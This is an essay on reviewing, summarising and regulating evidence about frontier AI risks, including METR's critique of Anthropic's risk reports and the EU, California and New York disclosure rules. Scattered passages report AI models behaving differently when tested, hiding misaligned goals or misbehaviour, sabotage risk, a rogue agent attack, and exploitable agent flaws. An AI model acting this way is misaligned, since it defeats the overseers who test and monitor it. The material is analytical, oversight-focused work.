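The Network's document leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help with two of the three kinds of evidence in the certainty table, or with deciding what to write in the table. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says the members will next address other common issues, particularly agents. STREAM has some preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix.

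### Are reviews too slow for AI?

A full systematic review often takes more than a year, and the models it covers may be off the market by the time it comes out. Developers and officials who have to decide next week can reasonably doubt that such a review would help them.

One method is a living review, which reviewers update whenever important new evidence appears. They keep the same protocol and repeat the search at regular intervals, perhaps every month. This suits questions that stay relevant as models change, such as how accurately written tests predict success in a laboratory. It also means that reviewers set the rules before they see an awkward result.

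A living review's conclusions can change with each update. It also costs more than a one-time review because someone has to keep updating it. Repeated testing produces more false positives. If there is no real effect and the reviewers test for one at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. They can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each test. They also need a fixed rule for when to update, because otherwise they could add welcome studies sooner than unwelcome ones.

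The other option is a rapid review, which uses a simplified version of the same methods and can be finished in weeks. The reviewers may save time by asking a narrower question, searching fewer places or having one person do work that two would normally do, but these shortcuts remove some of the protections. With only one rater, nobody may notice a convenient exclusion. If the reviewers skip unpublished evidence, they could repeat the mistake of the doctors who thought that 94% of antidepressant trials had been positive. Skipping it is probably the worst shortcut to take in AI, because developers hold so many of the results.

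Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and Devane (2024), writing for Cochrane's group on rapid reviews, recommend that such reviews keep the full GRADE assessment. That seems right, since rating one or two outcomes takes little time compared with the search, and a rapid review has more need to state its uncertainty honestly. A rapid review should also list its shortcuts beside the conclusion. A summary that says "a review found" without the word "rapid" presents the finding with the authority of a full review, even though some of the full method's safeguards were missing.

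Much of the work can also be done before a model exists. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration for AI as planning and approving the experiments, and even a draft report of the results, before evaluators get access to the model. Reviewers could likewise agree on a certainty table's claims, rows and reasons for lowering a rating before they see any results. When the model arrived, two people could fill in the numbers and defend the ratings in days. They would still need the developer to share all its results, including the ones it would rather not publish.

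## Who writes, reviews and approves the summary

After reviewers have rated the evidence, someone writes the summary for officials, and someone else may have the right to change or block it. AI developers usually write the account of their own models, sometimes with outside review. Independent experts write the *International AI Safety Report*. In climate science, scientists draft the summary and governments approve it line by line.

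| Document | Who writes it | Who comments | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Anthropic | METR, in separate reviews | Anthropic, which could also veto METR's review of the research section |
| *International AI Safety Report* 2026 | A chair and more than 30 writers | Experts nominated by governments, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Nobody outside the writing team |
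| The climate panel's Summary for Policymakers | Scientists chosen from nominees | Outside experts and governments | In practice, any government that refuses to agree to a line |

### A miscounted answer at Anthropic

In one section of its report, Anthropic assessed whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, which might abruptly speed up AI progress or shift power between countries. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from this to be "very low".

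Anthropic's tests gave that judgement little support. Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal suite. In another it scored 0.613, just above Anthropic's 0.6 limit for ruling out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, asking them whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

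Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR objected in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that "none" was inaccurate, because fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one of the five had never directly answered the question.

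METR's objections to the survey matter more than the miscount. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the capability out. Anthropic also followed up only with staff whose answers implied a higher risk, so any mistakes among the reassuring answers went uncorrected. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

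For each major claim, METR gave separate verdicts on whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. On the claim that the risk was very low, METR found "significant issues" with the reasoning but agreed with the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

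A briefing could therefore truthfully state that METR agrees with Anthropic, or that METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. An official needs both, because the agreement is about the model, while the finding of inadequate evidence is about how well Anthropic can show that a model is safe. That finding will matter more for the next model, which won't yet have months of public use behind it.

METR's severity labels can also hide flaws in Anthropic's argument from a regulator who counts only critical issues. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is likely to change the key conclusion, and it found no critical issues. But METR wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. Favorable outside evidence thus lowered the severity rating of a flaw in Anthropic's argument.

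METR wrote two versions of the review. METR (2026) recommends the original, which covers the report as METR received it. The updated version assumes that Anthropic will correct the miscount, so its summary mentions no problem with the presentation of the evidence. METR was right to publish both, with a list of the differences. If it had published only the updated version, readers would not know that Anthropic had made the mistake, and developers could use outside reviews to fix their errors without disclosing them.

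### What an outside review can and cannot do

When a developer writes the summary and an outsider reviews it, the people who know most about the model have to set out an argument that someone else can challenge. The reviewer can also raise questions the developer left out. For example, METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research without automating all of it, such as by running every experiment while people only chose the direction. But the developer still chooses the claims and the headline, and an official may read only the developer's document.

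The review also came late. METR began work on 6 March and published its review on 8 May. METR notes that neither the review nor Anthropic's argument applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing and let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company make only redactions. METR had already gone further in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which it wrote and which the four participating companies had no right to approve. However, METR cautions that this pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

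METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in each of three reviews. METR (2025) accepted that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, despite some doubt about whether the tests would reveal "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the same risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's conclusions may well have been right each time, but these agreements don't show whether Anthropic would have allowed METR to publish an outright disagreement.

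Some of METR's verdicts also depend on information that readers don't have. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes between reporting a private fact and reporting only a conclusion based on it. METR did both in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR reported that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that a basic human check had found those no more worrying than the rest, so readers can weigh these facts themselves. Elsewhere METR marked issues as "resolved by private correspondence". Where it doesn't explain what Anthropic said, readers have to trust METR's judgement.

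Outside review is still optional for most of these reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body connected with Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of them, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust should at least demand an audit next time.

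### Independent authors with the final say

Developers do not write the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. Senior advisers, a panel nominated by governments, 18 companies and about 30 civil society organisations then comment on a full draft, with the panel giving only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues say the writers incorporate this feedback "where appropriate".

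A developer can therefore correct an error about its model, but neither a developer nor a government can delete an embarrassing paragraph. A persuasive comment may still change the text, and big companies have the resources to write many of them. The lists of reviewers also don't fully separate companies from civil society. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, is listed under civil society.

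Independent writers also have interests, which a regulator can't learn from the word "independent" alone. Bengio's affiliations include LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI, and the writing group includes people from Apollo Research and Epoch AI, which produce some of the types of evidence that the report summarises. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of Mila, Bengio's research institute, form the secretariat. These connections don't show that the text is biased, and it would be hard to find 30 competent people with no connection to the field.

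The choice of scope is less visible than the choice of words. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio explains that a narrower scope suits an area of high uncertainty and complements other work, including that of a new United Nations panel. Those reasons are sensible, but a minister who read only the 2026 edition might wrongly conclude from the omission that bias had become less important.

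The main drawback of giving writers the final say is that nobody else has to accept the result. A government can ignore a finding it dislikes without contradicting anything it has signed. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of the governments that supported it. Its list of countries that nominated panel members includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

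### When governments approve every line

Governments and organisations nominate experts to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and gender. According to Bommasani, the authors try to reach agreement through discussion rather than votes. Outside reviewers comment in several rounds. Government delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line with the authors until no government objects. A government cannot easily dismiss the approved summary as the opinion of some scientists.

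The 2014 summary by Working Group III, which assesses ways of limiting climate change, shows the drawback of having governments approve the text. At the approval meeting in Berlin, governments removed figures that showed emissions for countries grouped by income. They also cut much of the section on international cooperation. Countries were about to negotiate who should reduce emissions, and some feared that the figures would be used against them. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on cooperation, complained publicly that governments had rejected text that conflicted with their negotiating positions.

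Governments removed the comparison, which left policymakers with less information on the question they were about to negotiate. They had a partial defence, because any grouping of countries makes some look more responsible than others, and so does the choice between total emissions and emissions per person. But the scientists could have shown several defensible groupings instead. The deleted material stayed in the full report, where a determined reader could find it. If governments approved a summary of confidential AI tests in this way, readers would have no full report to check.

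Unanimous approval gets harder to reach as the group grows. If each government has an independent 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, the chance of at least one objection is about 10% with 10 governments (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63% with 100. Writers who expect objections will start with vaguer sentences. Line-by-line approval also takes a long time. The IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years, a pace far too slow to keep up with AI models.

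For AI, the United Nations chose a process closer to independent authorship. Under the 2025 General Assembly resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, members serve in a personal capacity and disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Governments discuss the panel's yearly summary report but do not approve it line by line, which protects the text from deletions like those in Berlin. But disclosing an interest does not remove its influence, as the trials of drugs with declared sponsors showed, and governments have less reason to stand by wording they did not approve.

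Line-by-line approval probably makes sense only for a few statements that change slowly, such as what governments mean by a dangerous capability. For findings about a particular model, it would be better to let governments comment publicly and leave the final wording to the writers.

### How wording changes what a reader believes

Whoever has the final say over a summary's wording can change what readers conclude without changing any result. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2014. They took abstracts that put a favourable slant on cancer trials with no significant effect on the main outcome, and rewrote them without the slant. Clinicians who read the slanted versions rated the treatments as more beneficial than clinicians who read the rewritten ones did. The first group also rated the trials as less rigorous, so they may have sensed that something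 was wrong and still been influenced. Officials with less training in reading trials are probably at least as easy to sway.

"We found no evidence of a problem" is perhaps the most useful phrase to someone who wants to reassure. It is true of a thorough search, a careless one and no search at all. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous goal, and a test then finds nothing. If the test never raises false alarms and detects such goals with probability s, the remaining chance is:

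0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal. If a test that catches 90% of hidden goals finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1%. If the test catches only 20%, the chance falls to about 8%, which is little better than not testing. The summary should therefore include how likely the test was to find a hidden goal if there was one, or state that this is unknown.

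METR separated these points in its sabotage review. It agreed that Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and rated the reasoning behind that claim as sufficient. But it was uncertain about Anthropic's next claim, that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. METR worried that the model might recognise tests and behave better in them, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. An official who read only the first claim would not learn that METR had doubts about how well the assessment worked.

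A summary can also mislead by leaving out a denominator. Anthropic reported that it had surveyed 16 people, but anyone who copied "none of the participants" into a briefing could easily omit that number. Even if all 16 had answered no from the start and were a random sample of staff, up to about 17% of all staff could have thought otherwise (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). The same survey could also be summarized as "five of 16 initially gave a different answer", which sounds much less reassuring than "none".

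That caveat appeared in the model's system card, where METR learned of the five initial answers, but the risk report gave only the final count. When a writer puts a claim in the summary and its main qualification in another document, both are disclosed, but few readers will see the qualification. A qualification that could change the reader's decision should go in the same paragraph as the claim, and anyone who quotes the claim should quote both.

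Developers can also change how they define a dangerous capability. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, Anthropic stated that its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, saying that a model may give significant uplift would have come close to admitting that it met the threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague and might cover the help a good textbook gives. But "below the threshold" in two successive reports would suggest that nothing had changed, so when a developer changes a threshold, a summary should give the result under both definitions.

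### Likelihood, confidence and dissent

The IPCC limits its authors' choice of words by tying terms for likelihood to probabilities. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Authors express confidence separately, on a scale from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. For example, someone could give a 50% chance of heads with high confidence for a coin they know is fair, but with very low confidence for a coin they know nothing about.

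In the IPCC's vocabulary, the virus trial's 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical laboratory task would be "likely". A careful writer might add "low confidence", because the figure comes from a post-hoc analysis of a single trial. If a press officer changed this to "AI helps beginners" or "no proven effect", readers could see that the wording no longer followed the scale.

Without such a scale, two parties can use the same phrase but mean different levels of risk. METR and Anthropic both called the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". One reader might take this to mean a 1 in 100 chance and another a 1 in 100,000 chance, which a regulator would treat very differently. Even a wide range, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000", would give an official more information than the phrase, although numbers for unprecedented events are partly guesswork and can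 look like measurements in print.

A public log of comments and replies shows who asked for a change and why the writers accepted or refused it. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' responses. If a company persuaded an AI report's writers to replace "dangerous" with "potentially concerning", readers could see the request and judge the reason. The log would discourage reviewers from lobbying for changes they would not defend in public. It would also discourage some useful comments, because an employee might not want to reveal that a published test had a flaw. Writers could keep such details confidential and still publish the requested change and their answer. They would also have to log comments made by telephone or in person, because lobbyists would otherwise make their requests that way to keep them out of the log.

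Minority statements stop a chair from hiding disagreement behind a compromise. Suppose seven of ten writers think a model's risk is low and three think it is high. "The risk may be moderate" would describe nobody's opinion. Reporting the seven-to-three split and letting each side explain which evidence it trusts would be more informative. Bommasani notes that IPCC reports may set out alternative interpretations and attach comments from dissenting authors or reviewers. But an interested party could use a minority statement to make a settled question look open, as tobacco companies did with doubts about smoking. Reporting the minority's size, interests and reasons makes this harder but does not prevent it.

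Seeing the developer's conclusion first may also bias a reviewer towards it. To reduce this, a developer could first send only its methods and results. The reviewer would rate the evidence and write down what it supports before receiving the developer's conclusion. METR came close to this separation when it wrote that Anthropic's report alone would not have convinced it, but it had read Anthropic's conclusion before deciding. The extra step would take perhaps a day. It works better before release, when the decision is still open, because a reviewer can guess what a developer concluded about a model it has already released.

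### When AI models do the analysis

All these procedures depend on people reading the evidence, but in 2026 some of the most important evidence was too long for people to read. Working for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They relied on AI agents for much of the analysis because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts from agents that had run for several days.

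The AI agents used in the investigation often produced output that left out key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand. One investigator half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", in a thread archived by The Code. The agents were about as capable as the ones they were examining, but using them to oversee or understand the attack was still not easy. The investigators' report discloses these problems with examples, so readers can discount the findings that depended most on AI.

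In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) treated the episode as a real-world test of whether people could use AI to counter a rogue AI, and wrote that the idea "came up short". The evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because a rushed investigation after an attack is a poor test of, say, a monitoring system that developers have spent months building. An official who saw only the headline would see a general claim without learning that it rests on one difficult week's work.

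Even a fairly accurate AI classifier can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. If 10 of 1,000 transcripts show an agent hiding evidence, and the classifier judges 95% of both guilty and innocent transcripts correctly, it will flag about 9 or 10 guilty transcripts and about 50 innocent ones. A summary reporting "about 60 cases" would give about six times the true number. People could remove most of the false alarms by reading the 60 flagged transcripts. They should also read a random sample of the others, because a classifier that misses one kind of deception may miss it every time.

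The model that does the analysis may come from the developer whose model is being examined. For its February risk report, Anthropic tested a variant of Opus 4.6 with fewer refusals and used Opus 4.6 itself to score the behaviour. The scores showed a modest rise in measures of deception and self-serving bias, still within the low range of Anthropic's recent models, so the scorer did not simply rate a related model as faultless. But if the two models have the same blind spots, the scorer could miss some faults. Anthropic later used its own models to rate how much of its AI research its models lead. Those ratings could be too high if a model overrates its own contribution, or too low if its developers trained it to be modest. Having another developer's model and a few people rate the same sample would show how much the choice of rater matters.

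AI models also tend to overstate findings when summarising them. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee reported in 2025 that chatbots' summaries of scientific papers often made broader claims than the papers themselves, and did so more often than summaries written by people. A chatbot might turn "beginners using mid-2025 models did not finish the laboratory tasks more often" into "AI does not help beginners make viruses". Asking the chatbots to be accurate did not solve the problem. Developers have since replaced the models in that study, so its error rates may not apply to current models. The investigators' experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that overconfidence, at least, remains a problem.

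An AI-written summary can still be better than none, and a civil servant who has to read 300 pages overnight also makes mistakes. The safest approach is probably to have the model find passages and a person write the claims. Each claim should link to its supporting passage so that others can check it quickly. The writer should also state which model was used, its instructions, and which findings no person has checked. If a developer used its own model to draft the summary of a risk report, officials should treat the draft as the developer's work, reflecting the developer's interests, even if it sounds neutral.

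## What regulators can demand, verify and conclude from uncertain evidence

The law determines whether a regulator can see the evidence behind a developer's summary or test the model, regardless of who drafts the summary. If the evidence is still ambiguous after any review or testing, the outcome depends on how sure the regulator has to be before it acts.

### What developers must send to the European Union

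The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. Most of these developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, according to the European Commission. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer that signs it to write a Model Report and send it to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The developer can redact only what national security laws require. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

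The developer has less freedom over the contents than with a system card. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and explain how it scored the tests and how it tried to draw out the model's abilities. It must also justify its view that the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A developer that had scored its model in three ways, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, would struggle to defend reporting only one of the scores. The developer still judges which results are "relevant", but it must keep a detailed description of the evaluations it did under the Code and give it to the Office on request.

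The Model Report also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops the developer from picking flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss a problem. If a model deceives its user in 10% of test conversations, there is a 59% chance that five random conversations contain no deception (0.9⁵). To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens in 1% of conversations, an official would need about 300 samples. The Office can ask for more samples and probably should in most cases.

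Appendix 3.5 of the Code also requires developers to have independent outside evaluators test the model. A developer can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that already qualifies as a safe reference, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A developer that found no qualified evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

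An evaluator is "independent" if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. The definition doesn't settle whether free computing credits create financial dependence, which matters for an evaluator such as METR. The developer chooses the evaluator and has to explain its choice, but it can still look for a lenient one. SecureBio had four days with Astra, far less than the 20 business days that Samwald and colleagues give as an example of an appropriate minimum for most tests.

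The developer must attach the outside evaluators' reports, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A strict agreement could therefore prevent the Office from seeing a full report until the Office demands it.

### What California and New York receive

California gets much less. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers frontier models, which it defines by the computing power used to train them. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It does not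 have to send the data behind either summary.

Developers can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, along with information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. The quarterly summary is confidential, and developers have little need for a right to redact it because they decide what goes into it.

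SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This should deter developers from inventing test results, but it would do little about slanted wording. For example, a developer that wrote of the virus trial, "beginners with AI were no more likely to finish", could point out that the sentence is accurate.

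According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have sent the Attorney General a fair summary of the outcome, so the state would have had an outsider's account too. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has almost the same rules as California's on summaries, redactions and misleading statements (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). However, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, has to agree to any schedule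 for summaries other than a quarterly one. The department also has broad power to make rules, so it might eventually ask for more than summaries.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the summary? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What does the regulator receive? | A full Model Report | A published summary for each new model, and a confidential one on internal use, usually every quarter | The same as in California |
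| Must the developer supply underlying data? | Yes: at least five random samples per relevant evaluation, and more on request | No | No, unless new rules require it |
| What can it withhold from the regulator? | Only what national security laws require | Anything it can leave out of a summary without misleading | The same as in California |
| What can it withhold from the public? | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets, and details that could harm security or public safety | The same as in California |
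| Must outsiders test the model? | Yes, with two exceptions | No | No |

The definition of an incident also affects what reaches a regulator. The EU Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably qualify. California and New York require reports of "critical safety incidents", and most categories in that definition involve deaths, injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage. A break-in that did less harm would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

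The developer makes that judgement first, and the evidence for it can be ambiguous. After incidents like Sol's attempts to hide its misbehaviour, one developer might report a growing danger. Another might find it reassuring that the model was caught, as METR partly did, and honestly conclude that it had nothing to report.

### How the European Commission can check a report

The Commission can seek evidence beyond the Model Report. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million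 for a later one, which is a tiny fraction of such a company's turnover.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a developer before it sends a request for information. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. These conditions protect companies from unlimited demands, but they also mean that an official needs some idea of what to look for. A good first request would be for a dated list of every test the developer ran on the model, which the official could compare with the Model Report.

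If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission conduct its own evaluation of the model. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and it can request access to the model through an API or by other means, including the source code. This is the strongest check in the three regimes because the developer neither picks the evaluator nor edits the result.

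Article 68 requires the panel's members to be independent of every AI provider, take no instructions from anyone and publicly declare their interests. Experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must meet the same standard of independence from providers. The rules are stricter about developers' money than about other interests. A researcher whose salary comes from a foundation that campaigns for tighter regulation could qualify, so officials should read the declarations.

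Before August, the Commission received information from developers and discussed compliance with them. It has since sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, as Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* points out that such a request is not a finding that a company broke the law. The requests concern how companies protect their systems and treat copyrighted material, so they do not test how the Office would handle a dispute over an ambiguous safety result.

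Reports from employees may prove as useful as formal requests. The Office has launched a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The engineer who could not get her account into Apollo's report could use such a channel to tell the Office which records to demand.

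### Tests by government institutes

Governments also test models outside formal investigations. With developers' consent, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run these tests. They can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which most nonprofits lack, and they don't need developers' fees to pay their staff.

Their tests have found problems that developers missed. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. This account comes from OpenAI, which rightly presented the cooperation as a success, but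 a regulator would also want to know about tests that went less well.

Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. CAISI works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Her criticism is strongest on access, since a developer can refuse a test or withdraw from an agreement. It is less clear that this ability to refuse or withdraw biases the findings. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and people would notice if one of them left after a bad report.

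Politicians can influence government testers too. Industry sources told the New York Times that the Trump administration had "sidelined" CAISI. In May the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to develop a way to vet new models. One option would have put intelligence and cybersecurity officials in charge. Hatheway objects that companies would help design their own review and a bad result would not necessarily stop a release.

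Governments also choose what their institutes study. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In its AI Action Plan a few months later, the White House told CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. Both decisions are defensible, and neither requires anyone to falsify a result. But, as with the narrower scope of the latest *International AI Safety Report*, readers may assume that the topics the institutes leave out matter less.

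### How likely must the harm be?

Suppose a regulator has read the reports, asked its questions and seen the government's tests, and thinks there is a 15% chance that a model will cause serious harm unless it is restricted. Whether that is enough to act depends on how bad it would be to restrict the model needlessly, compared with failing to prevent the harm.

Let p be the probability of serious harm, C1 the cost of acting needlessly and C2 the cost of failing to act. If the regulator acts, it makes a mistake only when the model was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C2. Acting is therefore better when:

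(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), so the regulator should act if:

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If needless action causes a loss of 1 and failing to act when action is needed causes a loss of 9, the regulator should act when the risk is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. At a 15% risk, the expected loss is 0.85 from acting and 1.35 from doing nothing, so the regulator should act. At 5%, the expected losses are 0.95 and 0.45, so it should not.

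Courts use different standards of proof for much the same reason. If wrongly ruling for the plaintiff is as bad as wrongly ruling for the defendant, the threshold is 50%, which matches the "more likely than not" standard in most civil cases. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

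The formula assumes that if the model is dangerous, acting prevents all the harm and causes no loss of its own. Real restrictions rarely meet both conditions. If a restriction causes a loss of 1 whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevents only half of a harm of 9, the regulator should impose it only if p × 4.5 is more than 1, which requires a risk above 22%. A developer's argument that a proposed rule wouldn't work is therefore relevant even if the model is dangerous.

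A "not significant" result is a poor substitute for this calculation. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that AI doubles a beginner's odds of making a virus, and for simplicity considers only one other possibility, that AI makes no difference. The virus trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so it had a 64% chance of missing it. If AI made no difference, it would have found no significant effect about 95% of the time. After a null result, the probability of a doubling is:

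0.5 × 0.64 / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 40%

If the official regards a doubling as serious harm and acts when the risk of it reaches 10%, the null result should not change her decision. This calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant, and she could estimate the risk better with the full data. But if she had required a statistically significant result before acting, she would have failed to act on a 40% risk, four times her threshold.

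### How to win without changing the evidence

A developer facing a 15% estimate and a 10% threshold can try to lower the estimate with better tests, but that takes time and may raise it instead. It might be easier to persuade the regulator that needless restrictions would do 2 units of harm instead of 1, perhaps because a foreign rival would take the lead. The threshold then rises to 2 / 11, or about 18%, and the regulator no longer has a reason to act. The test results stay the same, so an outside evaluator who checked every test would find nothing wrong.

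Campaigners can do the same in the other direction. If they convince the regulator that the harm would cause a loss of 99 instead of 9, the threshold falls to 1%. If the predicted catastrophe is large enough, almost any suspicion would justify a ban, and the regulator would block many safe, useful models. Estimates of loss deserve as much scrutiny as estimates of risk, but they usually come from lobbyists and economists, and safety evaluators don't check them.

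A party can also change the standard by redefining the harm. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is sensible, since restricting a model achieves little if the same instructions are in a library. But a developer could avoid the law by showing that the information is "similar", without showing that its model is safe. The law also covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk and sets no probability threshold, so two developers could both estimate a 5% risk and disagree about whether they have to mention it.

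The best protection is for the regulator to write down its threshold and its estimates of the two costs before it sees the results, much as an evaluator registers an analysis plan. It could still change them later, but it would have to explain why. It should also publish its estimate of the risk separately from its decision, so that a reader who disagreed with its cost estimates could substitute her own and see whether the decision still made sense.

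### The argument over evidence-based policy

Researchers disagree about whether demands for stronger evidence improve AI policy or just delay it. Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in 2024 that policymakers should set a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can prevent regulators from getting the evidence they need.

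As part of their case, they compare a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence" with members of Congress who made a similar argument about AI in 2024. The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't show that the later argument is wrong, because people who oppose a bad rule will also complain about a lack of evidence, sometimes rightly.

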